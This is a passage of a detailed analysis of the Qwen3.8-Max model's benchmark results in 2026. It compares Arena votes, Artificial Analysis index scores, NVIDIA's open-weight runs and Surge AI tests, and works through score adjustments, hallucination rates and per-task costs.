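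Length and formatting also influence votes. Arena corrects its text scores for style the same way it corrects for position, by estimating how much a feature such as length helps and then removing that effect. In August 2025, it switched the style correction off on its search board after noticing that style affected votes differently there. The method can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured, and a friendly or confident tone is much harder to measure than length.

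Arena's own data show that chat votes can differ widely from results on long work. Since June 2026, the site has also ranked agents on real jobs people give them, using signs such as whether the agent completed the task and whether the user complained. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) drew on more than a million of these sessions by 22 November. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points but ranked eighth for text on the same day, one point behind Opus 4.6, a model from February. OpenAI's models took six of the top 15 places on the coding index and none of the top 15 for text, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the text board since September.

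The coding index uses much larger tasks than the text board. Fable 5.2's typical coding job took an hour and cost $33.11, while its typical reply on the text board cost $0.24. Qwen3.8-Max was outside the top 15 of the 69 models on the coding index, and Alibaba's newer Qwen4-Max was 21st. In October, Arena replaced the index's measure of command-line errors after finding that the old one sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures.

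### Private testing before release

Willison (2025) called Chatbot Arena the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation" in a post about criticism of the site. The main criticism came from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Arena and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also argued that companies with more models on the site collected more of its prompts and votes, which they could use for training.

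Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result, even when the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions, each with a margin of ±10 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 5 points. The best of the ten scores will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or about eight points, which is as large as the gap between Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max in front-end coding.

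Arena replied that any developer may submit versions for testing, and that the version with the most votes may simply be the one people like best. This is a fair point when the versions differ, because the company then releases a better product. It doesn't answer the objection about luck, although a lucky score falls once more people have voted. In September 2025, Arena began to mark a score as "preliminary" if it had tested the model anonymously before release, and to keep the mark until there were enough post-release votes.

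Alibaba almost certainly tested Qwen3.8-Max on Arena before release. Both versions appeared on the leaderboards at about the time they were released, and Arena could hardly have collected enough votes in a few hours. Alibaba hasn't said how many versions it tested.

However, the August scores don't look like luck. Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,668 for front-end coding on launch day, 1,667 a week later and 1,669 in early September. Its text score moved by only one point in its first week. A score inflated by luck should have fallen as new votes came in, though slowly, because the early votes still count. The September version's score of 1,691 is less certain, because Alibaba announced it on the day of release and the model was ranked fourth soon afterwards.

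## What did Artificial Analysis find?

Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.8-Max fifth overall at launch, one point behind Kimi K3 and level with Claude Opus 4.8. It finished at or near the top in office work and customer service. But compared with its predecessor, it took far more steps, cost twice as much per task, and guessed more often instead of declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, under the same rules for every model, and grades the results with an answer key, a checking program or a panel of judge models. Alibaba's tables, by contrast, mix scores from several testers, and Arena's voters often can't tell whether an answer is right.

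### One procedure for every model

According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts, without worked examples, and lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow. When a request to a model's API fails, the software retries it up to 30 times, and staff review any requests that still fail. A busy server is therefore unlikely to lower a model's score much.

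Artificial Analysis also runs each agent test with one harness and one set of limits. On its Terminal-Bench 2.1 test, from which Alibaba took Fable 5's score, every model used the Terminus 2 harness and had up to two hours per task, or longer if the task allowed it. For office tasks, the firm uses Stirrup, its own open-source harness.

A common harness can still suit one model better than another, but here no developer chose it for its own model.

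The results apply to the model that Alibaba serves through its API. Artificial Analysis lists no index score for the downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Stirrup provides its image-viewing tool only to models that can process images, so the downloadable version, which can't, would have to do the same office tasks without it.

### What the index contained in August

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, combined nine tests, one of which contributed two scores:

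| Test | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office and professional work | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 16% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service at a bank | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 8% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 6% |
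| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 6% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Declining to guess | 4% |

The three agent tests at the top make up half the index, which suits Qwen3.8-Max because Alibaba trained it mainly for agent work. But the index is entirely in English and mostly text, so the model's advantage on images barely affects its score.

The June version also dropped IFBench, the instruction-following test, which the firm said "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". Qwen3.8-Max's 19.3-point lead over Fable 5 in Alibaba's table seems to contradict that. At a weight of 6%, the same as GPQA Diamond's, a lead of that size would have added about 1.2 points to Qwen3.8-Max's index score relative to Fable 5's. The firm made the change weeks before Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, so it can't have been a response to the model.

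### 56 or 58?

On version 4.1, the scores were:

| Model | Index v4.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| Fable 5 (with fallback to Opus 4.8) | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 |

The launch scores for both Qwen models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. The scores for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini are from June and use the same version of the index.

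The Artificial Analysis index puts Qwen3.8-Max and all four rivals on one scale, which Alibaba's tables don't do. Qwen3.8-Max trails Fable 5 by four points and Sol by three. The gap to Sol is a little surprising, because the two were nearly even in Alibaba's text table. This may be partly because the index leaves out Alibaba's in-house tests, and Qwen3.8-Max beat Sol on four of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ten points behind Qwen3.8-Max, level with Alibaba's previous flagship.

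*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, published later in August, gives Qwen3.8-Max 58 points instead of 56 because the index had changed. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1.1 of the index, which corrected the tasks and grading for τ³-Banking. It also made GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family as Sol, the grader for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. On the new version, Opus 5 has 63 points, Kimi K3 60, Qwen3.8-Max 58, Opus 4.8 57 and Qwen3.7-Max 47.

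Kimi K3's published score rose from 57 to 60, so comparing its old score with Qwen3.8-Max's 58 would wrongly put Qwen3.8-Max ahead. Artificial Analysis said that most models' scores moved by less than a point and that the largest rise was 2.7 points. Kimi K3's apparent rise of three points is consistent with this because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers. A rise from 57.4 to 59.6, for example, would appear as a rise from 57 to 60.

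Kimi K3's lead over Qwen3.8-Max grew from one point to two because of a new grader, although neither model had changed. The gap is therefore too small to matter much to a buyer. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out on 14 August and also beat Qwen3.8-Max, with a score of 60.

Scores on either version can't be compared with scores on version 5, which is harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October without GDPval-AA, SciCode or AA-LCR. The September model scores 34 on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*.

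### Office work: GDPval-AA

Qwen3.8-Max's most impressive result is on GDPval-AA, which has the largest weight. The test uses 220 tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. The model receives a request and any reference files, and must produce finished files, such as a report or spreadsheet. In Stirrup, it can search the web, read web pages, run commands and look at images. It has up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and any tool calls in it. It can also give up on a task and state why.

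A judge model then compares two models' anonymized submissions for the same task. Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three and turns the verdicts into Elo scores, with human experts' work set at 1,000. In September the panel consisted of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the August panel came from the same companies, any preference judges had for their own model family would have lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score.

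It scored 1,739, compared with 1,685 for Kimi K3 and 1,271 for Qwen3.7-Max. The standard Elo formula turns these gaps into expected win rates:

| Opponent | Opponent's score | How often judges should prefer Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,852 | 34% |
| Fable 5 | 1,743 | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,685 | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1,271 | 94% |

The Decoder reported that only Opus 5 scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* also lists Fable 5 ahead, by four points, a gap too small to matter in practice. In Alibaba's own tests of office work, Qwen3.8-Max also scored slightly below Fable 5, and it scored above Sol.

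Scores on this test are comparable only if they come from about the same date. Fable 5's score fell from 1,818 points in June to 1,743 in August, probably because Artificial Analysis had added new models and comparisons to the calculation. Qwen3.8-Max's August score is tied with Fable 5's August score but is 79 points below Fable 5's June score.

Qwen3.8-Max's 739-point lead over the human baseline is less believable. It implies that judges would prefer the model's work to an expert's about 99% of the time. Elo scores can become this extreme through indirect comparisons, in which a model gets credit for beating other models that beat people. Judge models may also give more weight to neat formatting and completeness than a client would, and miss errors that a specialist would notice. This problem affects comparisons between models less, since all the models produce polished files.

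This one test may explain almost half of the ten-point rise over Qwen3.7-Max. Artificial Analysis now converts the Elo score of another office test, AA-Briefcase, into index points by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. If it treated GDPval-AA the same way in August, the 468-point gain was worth

468 ÷ 2,000 × 20 ≈ 4.7 index points.

### τ³-Banking and the Agentic Index

In τ³-Banking, from the software company Sierra, an agent handles requests from simulated bank customers. Qwen3.8-Max scored 51.3%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. An earlier edition of the benchmark, about phone service, shows how such tests work. A language model played the customer, and the agent passed only if the conversation ended with the required result, such as the customer's mobile data working.

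Leading this test is an achievement, but even the best agent mishandled nearly half of the banking requests. The August update also corrected errors in Sierra's grading of agents that ran into trouble and then recovered, so scores from before and after the update aren't directly comparable.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max briefly led a second ranking from the firm, the Agentic Index. On 6 August, Wallstreetcn's *Artificial Analysis榜单* ("Artificial Analysis rankings") reported that it scored 55.4, ahead of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The previous best score for a Chinese model was Kimi K3's 50.1. An update that day then moved Qwen3.8-Max from first to second, apparently on the same ranking, since it had led no other overall index.

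The Agentic Index adds little independent evidence because it probably combined the only two tests in version 4.1's agent category, GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking. A model that ranked near the top on one and first on the other was bound to do well on the index. Terminal-Bench also requires an agent, but the firm counted it under coding.

The Agentic Index does help explain how Qwen3.8-Max could beat Kimi K3 by 5.3 points there and still trail it overall. If it matches the agent category, which had a weight of 34%, that lead was worth about 1.8 points on the main index. Kimi K3 finished one point ahead, so it must have gained about 2.8 points on the remaining 66%. Its average lead there was therefore

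2.8 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 4 points.

The other tests cover coding, science, factual knowledge and long documents. This comparison is rough because the overall scores are rounded, but it fits the companies' own figures, which showed Kimi K3 ahead at coding. The new finding is that Qwen3.8-Max looks stronger than Kimi K3 at office work and customer service when one tester runs both models.

### More guesses, no more knowledge

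AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in 42 subject areas, including law, health, business and software engineering. It had 6,000 questions in August. Each correct answer adds a point to a model's net score, each wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged.

Qwen3.8-Max's net score was ten points lower than Qwen3.7-Max's. Both models answered about 31% of the questions correctly, but the hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, that rate is

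wrong answers ÷ (all questions − correct answers).

With 1,000 questions and exactly 31% correct for both models, the results would look like this:

| | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 310 | 310 |
| Wrong | 159 | 276 |
| Declined | 531 | 414 |
| Hallucination rate | 159 ÷ 690 = 23% | 276 ÷ 690 = 40% |
| Net score | 15.1 | 3.4 |

The net score in this example falls by 11.7 points instead of 10, a difference small enough that rounding in the published percentages could explain it.

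The hallucination rate is calculated only over questions that the model got wrong or declined, so a rate of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of its answers are wrong. Users are more likely to care about the share of answers that are wrong, which in the example rises from 34% (159 of 469) with the older model to 47% (276 of 586) with the new one. The questions are deliberately hard, so everyday use would produce fewer errors, but a user who relied on the older model to decline questions it couldn't answer should check the new one's answers more carefully.

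The flat accuracy is consistent with Alibaba's own results, where scores on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam barely changed between the two versions. The extra guessing may be a side effect of training for agent work. If a grading system gives credit for completed tasks and nothing for stopping, a model will learn to attempt everything. Alibaba hasn't explained the change, and nobody has published a test of this idea.

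The main index hardly registers the problem. Non-hallucination has a weight of 4%, so a 17-point fall costs only

17 × 0.04 ≈ 0.7 points.

That is still most of the gap between Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 at launch. If Qwen3.8-Max had declined to answer as often as its predecessor did, the two models might have tied.

The other decline was on AA-LCR, which requires a model to combine information from very long texts. Qwen3.8-Max scored two points lower than Qwen3.7-Max, which lowered its index score by about 0.1 points. Grader bias against Qwen can't be the reason, since an older Qwen model graded this test until 6 August. The drop is small enough to be chance, but Alibaba's own results also show little progress in reasoning over long documents. Qwen3.8-Max gained 6.2 points on the recall test MRCR v2 but only one on LongBench v2, which needs more reasoning.

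### Why cheaper tokens led to a larger bill

Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. By this measure, Qwen3.8-Max costs more than twice as much to run as its predecessor:

| Model | Average cost per index task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (with fallback) | $3.25 | June |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.78 | June |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $1.14 | August |
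| Kimi K3 | $0.86 | August |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.57 | August |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $0.53 | August |

Alibaba had cut its token prices by 20%, from $2.50 to $2.00 per million input tokens and from $7.50 to $6.00 per million output tokens. If the new model had used as many tokens as the old one, a task would have cost no more than $0.42, but it cost 2.7 times that.

GDPval-AA shows where the extra tokens come from. Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, 4.6 times as many as Qwen3.7-Max's 14, but it used 15 times as many input tokens. Input tokens grew faster than steps because a language model keeps no memory between requests. At every step, the harness resends the whole conversation, including all earlier commands and their results, so later steps use more input tokens than earlier ones.

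Suppose the instructions and files at the start take up p tokens, and each step adds t tokens to the conversation. Over n steps, the model reads a total of

n × p + t × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With invented but plausible values of 4,500 tokens for p and 1,000 for t, the totals are:

- 14 steps: 63,000 + 91,000 = 154,000 tokens
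- 64 steps: 288,000 + 2,016,000 = 2,304,000 tokens

The second total is 15 times the first, which matches the measured growth.

Caching softens the effect on the bill. A provider can store the part of a conversation that it has already processed and charge less when the same text arrives again. Alibaba charges $0.25 per million tokens for such input, half of what it charged for Qwen3.7-Max. In the 64-step example, only 67,500 tokens are new, and the rest are repeats. With perfect caching, the input costs

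67,500 × $2.00 ÷ 1,000,000 + 2,236,500 × $0.25 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.69.

Without caching, it costs $4.61. The 14-step run on the old model would have cost about $0.11 with caching and $0.39 without. Input cost therefore rises about sixfold with caching and twelvefold without it.

Customers can't count on the lower figure because, as Notes by Lex points out, Alibaba's automatic caching isn't guaranteed to recognise repeated text. They can reserve a stored copy for five minutes at a time, but they pay $2.50 per million tokens to create it and $0.17 to read it. Artificial Analysis uses the cache rate it typically measures for each model, so a company whose software has long pauses between steps could pay more per task than the index's figure.

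The average cost per index task only about doubled, because many of the tests consist of a single question with no long conversation. For a company that mainly wants an office agent, the increase would probably be closer to the GDPval-AA example than to the average.

The extra steps seem to improve the work, given the 94% expected win rate over the old model. Whether they are worth the money depends on the alternatives. Kimi K3 scored one point higher overall and cost 25% less per task, although Moonshot charges more per token. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored one point below Qwen3.8-Max on version 4.1.1 and cost $0.40 per task. Qwen3.8-Max's output tokens cost less than an eighth as much as Fable 5's, but its cost per task is about a third of Fable 5's.

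### What this means for Alibaba's claims

In its press release, Alibaba promised advanced capabilities in coding, "real-life work", research and long-horizon tasks. Artificial Analysis's results support the claim about real-life work well, at least for office files and customer service. GDPval-AA also shows that the model can use 64 steps productively, but that is much shorter than the jobs of several days that Alibaba advertises. The evidence for coding and research is weaker, because Kimi K3's estimated four-point lead comes from the part of the index that covers coding, science and knowledge.

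The claim that Qwen3.8-Max beats Kimi K3 on key benchmarks looks stronger in Artificial Analysis's results than in the companies' own tables. On GDPval-AA, for example, one tester ran both models with identical tools, and Qwen3.8-Max led by 54 Elo points. Kimi K3 was ahead on both versions of the index, however, so this lead doesn't make Qwen3.8-Max the better model overall.

Alibaba claimed in July that Qwen3.8-Max was "second only to Fable 5", but this does not hold on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Even excluding Opus 5, which reached the public leaderboards after Alibaba made the claim, Sol and Kimi K3 both scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max. On GDPval-AA, the claim would have been correct in July, because Fable 5 was four points ahead and every other model available then scored lower than Qwen3.8-Max.

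## Did later tests and the September update change the picture?

Later tests were less favorable to Qwen3.8-Max than Alibaba's August tables. NVIDIA ran the downloadable weights and came close to three of Alibaba's scores, but its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score was more than ten points lower. In Surge AI's tests, Fable 5 did about twice as well as Qwen3.8-Max on professional jobs, and expert graders preferred the previous Alibaba flagship's everyday answers to Qwen3.8-Max's. The September version scored below the median on Artificial Analysis's newest index, and Alibaba replaced it in November.

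### NVIDIA's run of the open weights

On 27 August, NVIDIA (2026) released a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It also tested the original weights at 16 bits per parameter to show how much the compression reduced accuracy. NVIDIA appears to be the only outside organisation to have published scores for the weights themselves, whereas Artificial Analysis and Arena tested the model that Alibaba serves through its API.

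NVIDIA ran four of the tests in Alibaba's text table:

| Benchmark | Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | NVIDIA, original weights | NVIDIA, compressed | Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 92.55 | 92.58 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.6 | 41.43 | 40.55 | 41.4 |
| IFBench | 82.8 | 79.93 | 81.73 | 79.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 76.03 | 76.40 | 74.5 |

NVIDIA reproduced the GPQA Diamond score almost exactly, but this is a weak check because the test no longer separates the leading models.

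Using NVIDIA's lower score for Qwen3.8-Max would reduce its lead over Fable 5 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, from 19.3 points to 16.4.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the downloadable version scored 2.2 points lower than Alibaba reported, or about 54 questions out of 2,500. The cause could be a different grader or a different selection of questions. Some of the exam's questions include pictures, which the downloadable version can't accept.

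The Terminal-Bench score is 10.6 points lower, which is equivalent to about nine of the 89 tasks. Both of NVIDIA's scores are consistent with three attempts at each task, which would mean 203 successes in 267 attempts for the original weights and 204 for the compressed ones. Over that many attempts, luck would rarely move a score by more than about five points, so either the test conditions or the models must differ.

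Different test conditions are the more likely explanation. Alibaba used Claude Code and allowed five hours per task, while NVIDIA's model card doesn't list a harness or a time limit. NVIDIA allowed up to 262,144 output tokens, twice Alibaba's limit, so the model probably didn't run out of tokens. NVIDIA's result and the even lower score of 67.4 from Vals AI's time-limited run both suggest that Alibaba's two-point win over Fable 5 depends on the conditions Alibaba used.

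NVIDIA's scores for the new weights are all closer to Alibaba's scores for Qwen3.7-Max than one would expect after such a large upgrade. This doesn't mean the upgrade failed, because NVIDIA's test conditions might have lowered the old model's scores too, and Artificial Analysis measured a ten-point gain on its index when it tested both models itself. NVIDIA also didn't run DeepSWE, FrontierSWE or PaperBench, where Alibaba reported its largest improvements, so those gains remain unconfirmed for the downloadable version.

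### Does compression hurt the model?

NVIDIA's compression lowers most parameters from 16 bits to four. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software scales the numbers and rounds each one to the nearest available value. It uses sample conversations to choose the scaling. NVIDIA compressed only part of the network, which is why the model shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 instead of four:

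2.4 trillion × 2 bytes ÷ 2.5 ≈ 1.9 terabytes.

That is still more than Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. NVIDIA's sample command spreads the Qwen model over eight chips.

The rounding did no measurable harm. The compressed model scored higher than the original on five of the six tests NVIDIA ran. Alibaba's text table doesn't include the other two tests, SciCode (56.21 against the original's 54.44) and AA-LCR, which covers long documents (71.63 against 71.50). Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so the gains of up to 1.8 points are probably chance. If scores vary that much by chance, the small amounts by which NVIDIA scored below Alibaba on IFBench and Humanity's Last Exam probably mean little.

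Only one of the six tests, Terminal-Bench, requires long chains of actions, and small errors could add up over a job that lasts several days. For shorter work, a company could use the compressed version without expecting worse answers.

People who can't host the downloadable Qwen model can use it through the four providers that Artificial Analysis lists. Alibaba charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for it, the same as for the full API version. Both prices are well above the medians for large open-weight models, which are $0.53 and $2.10.

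### Professional jobs: a wider gap to Fable 5

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, compares Qwen3.8-Max with all four original rivals on four tests in its *Benchmarks* leaderboards. It doesn't say which version of Qwen3.8-Max it tested, so the scores could be for either the August model or Qwen3.8-Max-0902.

| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
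|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Finance | 8.8% | 18.3% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | 4.8% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Antidote (Elo) | 985 | 1,099 | 1,027 | 1,091 | 1,077 |
| Hemingway-bench (Elo) | 1,009 | 1,110 | 1,057 | 1,073 | 1,069 |

The two DAYJOB tests give agents long jobs of the kind that banks, investors, clinics and insurers handle. Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Qwen3.8-Max on both. In August, the two models were only four Elo points apart on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of office work.

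The tests differ in ways that could explain this. Each GDPval-AA task specifies the files to produce, but in DAYJOB: Healthcare the agent first has to work out what needs doing. Qwen3.8-Max may be good at work that is already defined but weaker when it must find the problem itself. The scoring may matter too. A polished but incomplete report can win a head-to-head comparison in GDPval-AA, but it scores nothing on a test with a strict pass mark.

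Surge AI's tax test, DAYJOB: Tax, has 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 passed none, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. An agent that met 90% of the criteria every time would also score zero, so a model with that score may still have done useful work, but a tax adviser would have to check and repair every return.

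The order below Fable 5 is less certain. In healthcare, nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with 250 attempts per model. If so, Qwen3.8-Max succeeded 12 times, Sol 11 times and Kimi K3 10 times, which is effectively a tie. In finance, Sol's three-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-Max's similar lead over Kimi K3 are more meaningful.

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed almost nothing on either DAYJOB test, consistent with its poor results on long coding tasks. It is more competitive across a broader range of tests, scoring 155.1 on Epoch AI's composite index in a mid-August table. That was 5.9 points below Fable 5 and slightly above the 153.2 of Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's earlier flagship. The uncertainty ranges of Gemini and Qwen3.7-Max overlap widely, so neither had a clear general advantage over the other.

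### Experts preferred the old model's answers

Qwen3.8-Max did worst on Antidote, where doctors, lawyers and engineers grade everyday answers. According to Surge AI, these graders read every word, check the citations and run the code. The model ranked 32nd of 47, below all four rivals and 66 points below its own predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max. If Surge AI uses the usual Elo scale, the expected results are:

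| Opponent | Opponent's score | How often graders should prefer the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1,099 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,091 | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,077 | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1,051 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,027 | 56% |

The gap between Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.7-Max is unlikely to be due to chance. Surge AI gives 95% ranges of 970 to 1,000 for Qwen3.8-Max and 1,040 to 1,061 for Qwen3.7-Max, which are far from overlapping.

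This is very different from Arena, where Qwen3.8-Max entered the text ranking in fifth place, eight places above Kimi K3. Unlike most of Arena's visitors, Surge AI's graders check whether an answer is right. The increase in guessing that Artificial Analysis measured may partly explain the difference, because a confident wrong answer that passes a quick reading would fail a citation check. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and people also ask different kinds of questions on the two sites.

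Newer models don't always do better on this test. Fable 5.1, for example, scored 34 points lower than Fable 5. Training for long agent work may not improve everyday answers much, and may even make them worse. The decline isn't inevitable, though, since Kimi K3 scored 32 points higher than its predecessor, K2.6.

Qwen3.8-Max again scored below all four rivals on Hemingway-bench, where professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing. Each rival would be expected to win between 57% and 64% of comparisons with it. Sol is the closest, but its score range (1,037 to 1,076) is still entirely above Qwen3.8-Max's (988 to 1,030).

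The older Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore appears to be a better choice than Qwen3.8-Max for someone who mostly wants advice or a well-written letter, even though it did worse on images and long jobs.

### sudo L7 and the rivals' successors

Surge AI's coding test, sudo L7, is named after the engineering grades at technology companies, where an L3 is a beginner and an L7 is senior enough to make decisions about whole systems. In its 60 tasks, an agent must navigate unfamiliar software, choose a design and notice hidden risks. Sometimes code that seems to do what the task asks still shouldn't be released.

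Of the original rivals, only Kimi K3 has a score on sudo L7. The table therefore includes newer models from the same companies, with Surge AI's other professional tests for comparison:

| Model | sudo L7 | DAYJOB: Finance | DAYJOB: Healthcare | GDP.xlsx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.6% | 42.5% | 48.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.9% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.2% | 36.5% | 31.2% | 23.1% |
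| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.7% | 8.8% | 4.8% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 17.0% | none | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16.1% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

Qwen3.8-Max tied for sixth place among 17 models on sudo L7, with a score of 16.7%. The five models ahead of it, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored between 31.1% and 50.6%. The other 12, including Qwen3.8-Max and Google's much newer Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 9.4% and 16.7%. On these tasks, switching to any of the top five would help a company far more than choosing carefully among the rest.

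Qwen3.8-Max's lead over Kimi K3 on sudo L7 is weak evidence that it is the better model. Most of the scores fit three attempts per task, which would give Qwen3.8-Max 30 successes in 180 attempts and Kimi K3 22. With only 60 tasks, that gap of eight could easily come from a few that happened to suit Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi K3's lead on DeepSWE is better evidence about ordinary programming, because DeepSWE tests whether the code works, while sudo L7 also tests whether a programmer should have written it.

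Competing models improved quickly on finance. Fable 5.1 scored twice as high as Fable 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini rose from almost zero to 30.5%. Qwen3.8-Max had been close to GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, but its score was barely a quarter of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

GDP.xlsx, which tests whether a model can answer professional questions from large spreadsheets, is the exception. Qwen3.8-Max came within three points of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and scored about double Gemini 3.1 Pro's 10.3%. The model seems much better at working inside a supplied file than at managing a whole job, which fits its strong results in Alibaba's document tests.

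### Qwen3.8-Max-0902

Alibaba trained the September version further for coding and office work and kept its token prices the same. According to TechNode, Alibaba offered it through its Qwen services and API. Artificial Analysis classes it as proprietary, so people who run the weights themselves still have the August version.

The evidence that the extra training helped is weak. Qwen3.8-Max gained 22 points on Arena's front-end board, but that gain is a poor measure of how well it repairs large existing programs, the kind of coding where it trailed Fable 5 most.

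The public DeepSWE leaderboard would be a better check. Epoch AI says each combination of model and setting is run four times on the full set of tasks. With 113 tasks, that makes 452 attempts. Even so, if the two versions' results differed on about 30 tasks, the new version would have to gain roughly ten points before the improvement clearly exceeded chance.

### Why 34 isn't a fall from 56

On version 5.0.2 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the September version scores 34. The August version had scored 56 on version 4.1. The two numbers come from different tests as well as different versions of the model, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless result:

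| What the tests measure | Version 4.1 (June) | Version 5.0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and document work | GDPval-AA v2 | AA-Briefcase v1.1, GDP.pdf |
| Customer service and business software | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 |
| Programming | SciCode | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond | HLE-Diamond |
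| Knowledge and guessing | AA-Omniscience | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
| Physics | CritPt | CritPt v2, hard subset |
| Long documents | AA-LCR | none |
| Scientific research | none | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |

Every test is either new or a new version. The change began in September, when Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0 and added AutomationBench. Even small revisions to the index matter because they can change which version of a test is used. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 for index version 5.0.1, while index version 5.0.2 uses Terminal-Bench 4.1.

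The old index included tests that strong models had nearly solved. For example, GPQA Diamond had a weight of 6%. At Alibaba's score of 92.6, it would have contributed

92.6 × 0.06 ≈ 5.6 points.

Almost every leading model got those points, so removing the test lowers all their scores without changing their order much. The best models have more room to improve on the replacement tests. On GDP.pdf, which tests whether a model can work with complex professional documents, the best score on Surge AI's leaderboard is 35%, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 30.7%.

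The scores of unchanged models also fell. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists Opus 5 at 51 and Kimi K3 at 44 on a later edition of the index, compared with 63 and 60 in August. A change in the index alone can therefore lower a model's score by a dozen points or more. Kimi K3's cost per task also rose, from $0.86 to $2.00. These figures may not come from version 5.0.2, so they can't show how far the September Qwen model trails Opus 5 or Kimi K3.

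Harder tests with hidden answers may also affect some developers more than others. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of AutomationBench tasks, which it developed with the software company Zapier, while Alibaba reported its August score on the 600 public ones. The September update raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%. A developer can't train a model on tasks it has never seen, so a high score on the private set is more convincing than one on the public set.

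### Below the median, slow and expensive

A fair comparison is with other models on the same version of the index. The September version's 34 is ten points below the median of 44 for the models that Artificial Analysis treats as comparable. "Comparable" is a loose term here. The firm groups proprietary models by a token price that assumes three input tokens for every output token, which for this model is

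(3 × $2 + $6) ÷ 4 = $3 per million tokens.

The top price group includes every model above $1, so Alibaba's model is compared with some that cost many times more per token. Even so, a score below the median means that most of the group did better.

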